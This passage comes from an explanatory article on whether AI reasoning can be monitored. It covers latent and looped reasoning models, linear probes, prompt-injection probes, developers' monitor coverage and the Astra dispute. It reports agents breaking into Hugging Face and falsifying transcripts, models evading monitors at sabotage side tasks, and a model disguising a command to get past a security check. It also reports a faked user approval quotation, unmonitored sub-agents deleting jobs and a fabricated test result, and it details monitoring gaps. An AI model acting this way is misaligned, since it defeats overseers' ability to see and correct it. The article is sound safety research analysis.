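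The tasks strongly favor this method because each has a hidden value with a name, and nobody had trained the models to hide it. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to these conditions. Like the logit lens, their procedure misses directions that have little effect on the unembedding matrix's output, and a Jacobian lens gave nearly the same readings. An intention to deceive has no single token, although a judge might infer it from related words. Outsiders can't run the procedure on closed models such as Claude and Gemini, in which other research has found similar gains from filler.

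The results with dots are consistent with the argument from necessity. Because the dots are the same whatever the model computes, they can't carry a result back to the early layers. They give the model more positions to work at in parallel, but no more layers in sequence. The readings on the equations fit this explanation. With filler, the intermediate values appeared at the same relative depths as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out real steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore lets a model do more silently, but a long enough chain of dependent steps should still require meaningful text.

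### Two monitors that fail on different cases

When the model writes only dots, a text monitor has no reasoning to read, but a vocabulary readout recovers most of the hidden values. Written reasoning can also show steps that a readout misses. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, the Jacobian lens showed little of how it got to 21. Anyone could have read that step if the model had written "4 + 17 = 21". These examples support using both methods.

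How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. If each misses 20% of misbehavior, together they miss 4% if their misses are independent and 20% if they miss the same cases. The filler study included no misbehavior, so it doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

There is some reason to expect that CoT monitoring and the Jacobian lens miss some of the same behavior. A habit that training has made automatic needs no written reasoning and, like Claude's line wrapping, may not appear in the lens either. If a model had learned to cheat automatically, both its CoT and the lens readout could look normal.

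## Models that reason in vectors instead of words

An ordinary transformer has to write a token before results from its last layers can get back to its first, and chain-of-thought monitors rely on this. Researchers have designed two kinds of model that avoid this constraint. One passes a vector back to the first layer in place of a token. The other runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. Both designs let a model take more steps in sequence without writing text. Filler such as a row of dots does not allow these extra steps.

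### Passing back a vector instead of a token

To write, an ordinary model scores its final state h against the vocabulary, picks one token, looks up that token's embedding and feeds it in at the next position. Coconut, a method from Shibo Hao and colleagues, skips the steps in between:

ordinary model: next input = embedding of the token picked from W_U norm(h)

Coconut: next input = h

CODI, from Zhenyi Shen and colleagues, first puts h through a small trained network. Both methods use a special token to switch the model into this mode, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*. After the model passes back a fixed number of vectors, another special token makes it return to writing and give its answer. Researchers call these vectors latent tokens, although the vectors match no entry in the vocabulary.

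Latent tokens save time. A GPT-2 model that wrote out its arithmetic used an average of 31 tokens per problem, while the Coconut version used about 9, including the answer. A vector can also carry several possibilities at once. If h gives "30" a probability of 60% and "20" a probability of 40%, an ordinary model writes one and drops the other, but Coconut passes on both. Hao and colleagues suggested that their model uses this to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel.

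Both methods train models on written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, and each stage of training replaces another written step with latent tokens until none are left. CODI trains one model in two roles, a teacher that writes its reasoning and a student that reasons in vectors. It adds a penalty for differences between the student's and teacher's internal states at one token just before the answer.

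### Running the same layers again

A looped model still writes ordinary tokens, but it sends its state through some of its layers T times before each one. This increases its effective depth without adding parameters:

effective depth = layers used once + T × looped layers

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times, so each token gets 192 layers of computation. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has eight layers. During training, it runs four of them once and the other four an average of 32 times, which gives an effective depth of 132 layers.

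*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two models also take in the text differently. Ouro receives the text once and then works only from its own state, while Huginn starts from random numbers and receives the text again at the start of every loop.

### What overseers lose

While a Coconut model feeds vectors back into itself, a chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to read. The design lets developers make this period as long as they like by allowing more latent tokens.

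A looped model still writes text that a monitor can read, but looping weakens the argument that the text must contain the reasoning. If a model with 60 layers ran all of them four times before writing each token, it could take 240 dependent steps per token instead of 60.

A Coconut model doesn't apply the unembedding matrix, W_U, to its latent tokens, so even reading them as words at the final layer is a guess about what the vectors mean. In a looped model such as Ouro, every loop, like the final one, ends just before the output layer. Olszowiec and colleagues therefore consider readings at the end of each loop more direct than an ordinary logit lens.

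Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers need only vectors as input, so researchers could still use them with both designs. But they would have to train or check these tools on the new kinds of state, since a tool that works on a layer's first pass, for example, may not work on its fourth.

### Reading arithmetic out of latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent tokens. They used one set of arithmetic word problems and two sets of logic puzzles, where the task is to work out from a chain of "is a" statements whether something belongs to a category.

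When the researchers cut the latent reasoning short on logic puzzles, the models usually reached the same answer without any latent tokens. Models that reasoned in text still needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning. Even so, the GPT-2 version of Coconut was right on 98% of the harder puzzles, compared with 74% for a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning.

To find the source of the advantage, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, after latent tokens, or after written reasoning. On the logic puzzles, the accuracy of immediate answers was within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy after latent reasoning. The apparent benefit of latent tokens had therefore come from the training. This counts against the idea that the models use latent tokens to search in parallel, at least on these puzzles.

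The original models needed their latent tokens for arithmetic, but the models that could answer in all three ways gained little from them. For these models, latent reasoning scored between 2.4 points worse and 5.9 points better than answering immediately, and 3.5 to 29.3 points worse than written reasoning.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then applied W_U to each latent token and took the ten highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The list for one latent token included 3 and 10, and the next list had 30 at the top. A later list included 5 and 8, the one after it had 40 at the top, and 70, the answer, appeared last.

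An automated search counted a solution as present if all its numbers appeared in a workable order. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the reference solution for 54% of correctly answered problems and some valid solution for 65%. This rose to 93% when the search could also take numbers directly from the question. For the other three models, the figure was 65–71% with the question's numbers but only 8–17% without them, because these models mostly store results, such as 30 and 40, rather than the numbers used to calculate them. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared only 2–8% of the time, so the lists were not broad enough to fit just any solution.

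The readout almost never showed operators such as plus and times, so a reader has to infer how the numbers relate, just as a reader of an ordinary vocabulary readout has to infer how "spider", "legs" and "eight" relate.

This search requires the solution in advance, and an overseer usually doesn't have it. A second method finds steps that could produce each number in the readout, then changes a number in the question and checks whether the readout changes as the step implies. If the step is 10 × 3 = 30, changing 10 to 12 should change 30 to 36. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a complete chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. Its success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower on wrong answers, and the larger Coconut model was up to 49 points less readable than the smaller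 one.

These checks show that the numbers in the readout depend on the question, but not that the model uses them to reach its answer. Earlier work by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues provides some evidence that it does. They copied activations between runs and found that CODI's latent tokens can store intermediate results.

### Why these vectors might not stay readable

Training on written solutions probably explains much of this legibility. Each of Coconut's latent tokens replaces a step that the model used to write, so the model may most easily learn to keep computing that step and represent the result near the direction of the result's own token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging result may be an artifact of this training. They expect vocabulary readouts to work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, where the reasoning is less closely tied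 to human language.

The design doesn't require the vectors to be readable. Suppose a model swapped the first and third numbers of every vector it passed back, and its first layer learned to swap them back. Its answers would stay the same, and so would its reward if training scored only the answers. But applying W_U to the vectors would no longer give the right words.

Vectors can also drift toward such a code gradually, because each training step can move a latent token slightly further from every word. A written token is always an entry in the vocabulary, so a model that reasons in text would have to give familiar words new meanings, which its pretraining discourages. A model that reasons in vectors still has to read ordinary text with the same layers, which may slow the drift. But training on final answers alone doesn't directly penalize the drift, so it may continue over a long training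 run.

### Testing monitors on written and latent reasoning

Losing the written reasoning matters less if other monitors can detect the same behavior. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitors on versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered immediately, wrote out their reasoning or used latent tokens. One latent version used CODI, and another used SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder trained to turn each latent token back into the written step it replaces.

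The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint. The researchers asked each question with and without a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The monitors received only the run with the hint. The original latent models used hints badly, and a correct hint reduced CODI's accuracy on math from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore first trained all the models to use hints.

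The table shows how often each monitor ranked a random run that relied on the hint as more suspicious than a random run that did not. A score of 0.50 is chance. The text monitors were language models fine-tuned for the task. Ferreira and colleagues published the scores on new datasets and the average change from familiar datasets. The scores on familiar datasets are calculated from those two figures.

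| Model, and what the monitor reads | Math, familiar | Math, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning: text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning: activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: logit-lens readout | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI: activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
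| SIM-CoT: logit-lens readout | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Written reasoning helped the monitor on math because it often contradicted the answer. When a model relied on a hint, its answer differed from its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On everyday questions, a model could easily write plausible support for the suggested answer, and the reasoning obviously conflicted with the answer in only 26% of such cases. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning in those cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, and the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

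Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is latent. They report that on math, the logit lens closes most of the gap between latent and written reasoning. However, most of the gain in CODI did not carry over to new datasets. The lens raised detection from 0.81 to 0.89 on familiar math, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 on new problems.

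The probes, which read activations at the answer, did best for most tasks and models, but in SIM-CoT they failed to transfer to new everyday questions, scoring barely above chance.

In the study, some latent tokens also remained unreadable despite training on written explanations. For everyday questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same pattern beginning with "People" for every latent token, and the logit lens mostly produced short fragments. The probe still detected reliance on the hint in familiar questions, so the information was present even though neither the decoder nor the logit lens put it into useful words.

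Relying on a hint requires little reasoning, so these results may not apply to a model that plans a series of harmful steps in its latent tokens. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether latent states would still reveal the behavior after reinforcement learning, and which probes would still detect it.

### More loops and less disclosure

Researchers can change the number of loops in a looped model and see whether its written reasoning becomes less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) did this with Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, using four, six and eight loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt gave the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it added a condition that the model should take into account. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, checked whether the chain of thought both mentioned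 and used this information.

Their score allows for the fact that a model sometimes succeeds without the extra information:

score = (share of successes that the monitor flags) / (share of successes due to the extra information)

Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without it. At least 60 of every 80 successes, or 75%, are due to the guess. A monitor that flags 60% of the successes scores 0.80, which is 60% divided by 75%. The researchers cap the score at 1 and don't penalize false alarms.

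The clearest changes came when the model was told not to mention what was driving its answer. As the smaller Ouro model went from four loops to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Its scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. Neither changes in accuracy nor the length of the reasoning explained the pattern. In some examples with more loops, the model treated the user's guess as an independent check on its work or left it out.

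Extra loops may have reduced the need to write, but they may also have made the model better at following the instruction to conceal. Another complication is that eight loops put the model outside its normal conditions. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, and Olszowiec and colleagues found that the Ouro base models predicted text best after three or four loops and got worse after that.

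Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The comparison is less precise because the models also differed in training data and methods. Extra loops can make some reasoning harder to monitor, but looping alone doesn't make a model opaque.

### What happens inside the loops

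Olszowiec and colleagues examined whether extra loops change what a model will write. They recorded the prediction after each loop in eight looped models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters. In six of them, 76–89% of answer tokens had their final top prediction after the first loop. In LoopUS, a looped version of an ordinary Qwen model, this was true of 33% after one loop and 96% after two. Huginn was the only model that settled gradually, reaching 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

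Few predictions change in later loops, which suggests that most tokens involve little hidden deliberation. But most tokens are also easy to predict, and the few that change could be the ones where the model chooses between options. A loop can also prepare information for later tokens without changing the current prediction. Predictions did not change noticeably more often on harder math problems, which is some evidence that these models don't use their loops to think longer about difficult questions.

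The Jacobian lens might find information that a loop prepares for later tokens. To fit the lens to a looped model, researchers can unroll the loop, treating 24 layers run four times as a stack of 96. Wang and Reid (2026) tried this, according to a summary by Olszowiec and colleagues. In Ouro, the lens failed at the boundaries between loops, although they could decode the states directly. In Huginn, it worked across only about two loops.

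This may be because the effect of a small change varies more from text to text as the change passes through more nonlinear layers, which makes the average less informative. If so, the lens would work over short distances but miss content that a model stores for use many loops later. The plain logit lens isn't an easy substitute, because in Huginn its readings alternate from one layer to the next and don't reveal a clear chain of intermediate results.

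### The dispute over Astra

Until September 2026, this was mainly a debate about small research models. On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. The report said the technique would make models reveal less of their thinking, but that this was not necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself.

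The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. In a longer version of the statement, included in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, Greenblatt thought that Astra's recurrence was probably limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning. The main worry was that developers would keep adding recurrence until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

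Greenblatt pointed to a recent incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of several companies, including Hugging Face. The investigators, Greenblatt among them, relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Finding out what had happened would have been much harder if the agents had reasoned in vectors.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have an effective depth of up to 200. A chain of 1,000 dependent steps would then require at least four written tokens along the way instead of nine. That would weaken the chain-of-thought monitor's guarantee without removing it, just as adding ordinary layers would. Pachocki's figure is reassuring about Astra, but it doesn't limit the depth of later models.

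OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, confirms that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to system card figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

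OpenAI's statements about the architecture are less clear. The safety overview doesn't mention recurrence. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions to Pachocki's post. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping, which implies some looping. But Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day when a leading lab trains a large recurrent model "is not today". The two statements are compatible only if Korbak meant a model with much more recurrence. In October, Wang and colleagues still described Astra's looped design as speculation.

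The evidence for recurrent depth in Astra is one anonymous source's report and remarks by OpenAI staff that mostly fit it. These statements don't specify how many times Astra runs its layers, or which layers it repeats. OpenAI's later study of the whole training process found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but this doesn't establish which architecture Astra uses.

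It is also unclear whether recurrence caused the drop in monitorability. Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for greater intelligence to explain. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that Astra can do math tasks of about 30 minutes without written reasoning, whereas its general abilities would suggest 5 to 9 minutes. The institute warned that the model may have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate the figure.

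The answer matters because developers can remove loops but are unlikely to give up general gains in ability. Wang and colleagues' comparison of looped and ordinary models partly supports OpenAI's explanation, though all the looped models were far smaller than Astra.

Outside researchers could narrow the dispute without learning the full design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report opaque serial depth, roughly how much computation a model can do in sequence before any of it has to pass through readable text. It suggests giving the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reveal little about the architecture. An outside evaluator could check the figure by interviewing employees. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate with each other in vectors. Those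 messages could escape monitors even if each agent's depth were small.

### How common these designs are

Latent reasoning is an active research field, but the open models are small. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's largest model had about a billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues used a model of about the same size, the largest for which both CODI and SIM-CoT were available. Olszowiec and colleagues examined looped models from several independent groups. Most open looped models have had only basic pretraining, and Wang and colleagues knew of only one family, Ouro, that could both reason well and run with different numbers of loops.

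Among widely used models, the only evidence of latent reasoning is the reports about Astra, which OpenAI describes as still dependent on written reasoning. Outsiders can't tell how far companies have gone with unreleased models, so Redwood Research wants the reports to include internal prototypes, beginning with any that match the best public models of six months earlier.

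## What developers' oversight relies on, and monitors that skip the vocabulary

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers now oversee the AI agents they run internally mainly with other AI models. The monitors that developers describe mostly read text. Some methods read activations instead, and others respond only to what an agent does.

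### What the companies say they use

| What the method relies on | Methods | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens that name the content of a state | Jacobian-lens audits, so far in research | Anthropic |
| Sentences that describe a state | Natural language autoencoders in audits before release; production monitors that translate activations into text | Anthropic |
| Written reasoning that reveals the behavior | Monitors that read chains of thought | Anthropic, OpenAI |
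| The model's own judgment of a conversation | Self-assessment after each response | Anthropic |
| None of these | Prompt-injection probes; classifiers that block actions; scans for network addresses; sandboxes; reviews of code changes | Anthropic |
| None of these | Probes that prevent seriously misaligned actions, as a research goal | Google DeepMind |

Most of these entries come from Anthropic's documents, so a gap in the table doesn't mean a company lacks a method. The Google DeepMind entry describes an aim rather than a deployed system. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced that the company's interpretability team had turned from fully reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems.

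Self-assessment is hard to classify. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers use a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to ask whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It is meant to detect misuse by people, and anyone with access to the conversation can verify the result. It would be a poor way to check the model's own motives, since a model that hides its motives could also lie when asked about them.

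Anthropic also runs monitors over records of its internal use. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives their coverage. One monitor reads only what the model wrote and covers all the written reasoning from common agent software. A stronger monitor also reads the prompt, but it samples only 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to people.

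If the stronger monitor samples each action independently at a rate of 0.2%, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of an agent's 100 actions. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in this part of the traffic. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

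OpenAI had a gap in coverage too. Its chain-of-thought monitor was not running while agents ran a cybersecurity benchmark at the company in July 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, happened during that benchmark. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The outside investigators, from Redwood Research and the evaluation organization METR, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either. So investigators of one of the most serious incidents so far apparently had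 only text to work with.

### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards) compares how often the model evades a monitor that can see its reasoning and one that can't. In the test, called SHADE-Arena, the model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of the monitor, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor saw only its visible outputs, and in 16–17% when the monitor also saw its reasoning.

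The model therefore had about a third fewer successes at its side task when the monitor could read its reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the model rather than the monitor, because a hidden scratchpad also lets the model plan the task freely.

Mythos 5.1 does not need much written reasoning for such tasks. In LinuxArena, where the agent operates a real Linux machine, it was given harmful side tasks such as stealing a password or weakening a firewall rule. It completed the side task undetected in about 22% of attempts with its extended reasoning turned off and 13% with it on. The most effective prompts told the model that a reviewer would read everything it wrote, prohibited any mention of the side task, and restricted each turn to a short fixed format. These side tasks require little planning, so a model does not need to write anything revealing to complete them.

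Anthropic's overall safety argument also depends on how much its models can do covertly. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. The previous report, from February, had an appendix on the models' "limited opaque reasoning capabilities".

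### Anthropic's move toward reading activations

In November, Anthropic replaced these models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the new model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations.

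Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that do this, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. So as Anthropic becomes less confident in models' written reasoning, part of its response is to translate their activations into text. These monitors don't need the model to write down its reasoning, but they still need its internal states to have content that words can express.

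The audit of Mythos 5.1 illustrates what the translations add. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had no tools for running code, so a careful reader of the transcript could tell that the result was invented. The natural language autoencoder's description added that the model knew it "never actually ran it". This claim about the model's knowledge is much harder to verify than the fabrication. The auditors mostly applied the tool to transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, so the audit provides little evidence about whether the tool would find problems that other methods miss.

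### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version of its August report. The omission is reasonable, since a public description could end up in a future model's training data, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are. METR did have some access, and one of its staff spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

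METR's later review of the August report was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

The amount of misbehavior that monitors miss is especially hard to learn from public documents. A company can count the cases its monitors flag, but it can measure the miss rate only by planting known cases or finding missed ones in some other way. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside developers and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover all internal deployments, would detect a rogue agent, and are themselves trustworthy. They have announced a pilot with OpenAI. Anthropic plans to give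 outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it proposes publishing figures on how well it oversees its agents.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe reads an internal vector without turning it into words. It computes a single number:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To build a probe for prompt injection, researchers could collect documents with and without hidden instructions, run the model on all of them, and save h at the same place each time. They label each saved vector 1 if its document contained an injection and 0 if it didn't. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b. A common choice is to convert the score into a probability,

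p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

and to minimize the average of −log p over the vectors labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) over those labeled 0. This penalizes confident mistakes most.

The two toy states (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) had the same vocabulary readout, but a probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0 gives them scores of 5 and −5, or probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. The probe doesn't use the unembedding matrix W_U, so it works even if W_U ignores the third number or no token names what that number represents. This is why probes could recover Qwen's counts when the logit lens couldn't, and why they could detect reliance on a hint in latent tokens that a trained decoder failed to explain. DarkLens, the detector that measures the weakly read part of a state, also doesn't need to translate the state into words.

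Developers use the probe as a monitor by choosing a threshold and flagging any score above it. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, which soon outnumber correct flags when the behavior is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and a probe catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. Developers can set a much higher threshold, or use the probe as a first filter and send what it flags to a monitor that needs more compute.

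Probes make good first filters because they add almost no computation. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a stream 4,096 numbers wide, a probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 8 billion, about two million times as many. The probe reuses h, which the model has already computed, whereas a separate language model used as a monitor has to process the whole transcript again.

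### Probes against prompt injection

Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes in some of its products. The system card describes them as a safeguard layer that inspects the results of tool calls, such as web pages and files, before the model acts on them. "Probe" usually means a classifier on activations, but this description would also fit a classifier that reads text.

The security company Gray Swan tested the models in 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker, which had 200 attempts at each. It then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended reasoning on.

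| Model | Earlier attacker, without probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, without probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes cut the attack success rate by more than three-quarters for Fable 5.1 with either attacker, but by only about a fifth for Sonnet 5 with the stronger attacker. Repeated attempts still often worked, and the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with probes.

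The Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe the older Opus 4.8, because cybersecurity safeguards redirected most of Fable's requests to that model. All of the stronger attacker's successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers the test harsher than real conditions, because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios. The tables report only the attacks that got through, so they don't show how often the probes interrupted legitimate work.

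When the model operated a graphical desktop, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only 0.07% of the time without the probes, and adding them made no difference. In a browser test, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that approves or blocks tool calls. Together they reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of 1,100 attempts to none. The test doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the probes.

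### What a probe assumes instead

A probe needs labeled examples, and people or language models usually choose and label them by reading text, so training a probe still depends on words. For example, a probe for prompt injection doesn't require finding a token for it in the model's state, but someone has to decide which training documents contain an injection. Nobody would have built a probe for a harmful tendency that nobody had thought of, whereas a verbalizer or a list of top tokens can at least show an overseer something unexpected.

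The property must also be linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the states that have it from those that don't. If a model stores the hour as a point on a circle, a straight line can separate morning hours from afternoon hours but not even hours from odd ones, which alternate around the circle. A nonlinear classifier could separate them, but it would also have more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

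The assumption most likely to fail is that the training cases resemble the case that matters. Researchers can easily produce examples of a model lying because a prompt told it to, but they have few confirmed examples of a capable model deceiving its developers for reasons of its own. The two may look different internally. Even a modest change in the data can make a probe fail. In the tests on latent-reasoning models, one probe worked on familiar everyday questions but barely beat chance on new ones.

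### Information the model does not use

A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that the information is in the state, but not that the model uses it. Success on the training examples may not show even that the information is there, because a wide vector gives the probe so much freedom to fit. With 2,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even ones assigned by coin flips.

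A model's internal states retain many facts about the text simply because the model computed those states from it. For example, a probe could recover Qwen's count, but the model mostly did not use the count to answer.

How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. For prompt injection, an overseer wants to know whether a document contains hidden instructions, and a correct alarm is useful even if the model would have ignored them. For deception, the overseer wants to know what the model is trying to do. A deception probe could instead respond to deception as a topic, and fire when the model summarizes a spy novel. To rule this out, researchers can include such texts among the negative examples, and change the model's internal state along the probe's direction to see whether its behavior changes.

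### Watching what the model does

Other monitors look for actions and their effects, so they don't need access to activations or readable reasoning. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

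Developers can also search for traces afterward. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it missed a set of transcripts in which a fourth later turned up. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

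Commands and network addresses are also text, but their meaning is less open to change than that of written reasoning. A model could give a word in its chain of thought a private meaning, but what a command does depends on how the computer interprets it. A model can still disguise a command. When a malfunctioning security check blocked Fable 5.1's commands, the model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognize it, and another safeguard blocked the attempt. In another case, a destructive operation required the user's approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written.

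UK AISI wants monitoring to detect unsanctioned strategies as well as unauthorized actions, but each step of a harmful strategy can look ordinary and be something the model has permission to do. In one of the institute's tests, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve the change. Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect because the model takes no forbidden action.

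Effects can also come too late to help. An agent at Anthropic started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned about the unmonitored agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

An action monitor also cannot detect an intention before the model acts on it, and the action may not reveal the intention afterward. In the four incidents, Anthropic could establish which systems the models had entered. But the models had been told in the evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the same actions could come from a model that believed this or from one that knew it was false and continued anyway. At the end of August, Anthropic had not determined which was true and was using interpretability methods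 to look for the answer in the models' internal states.
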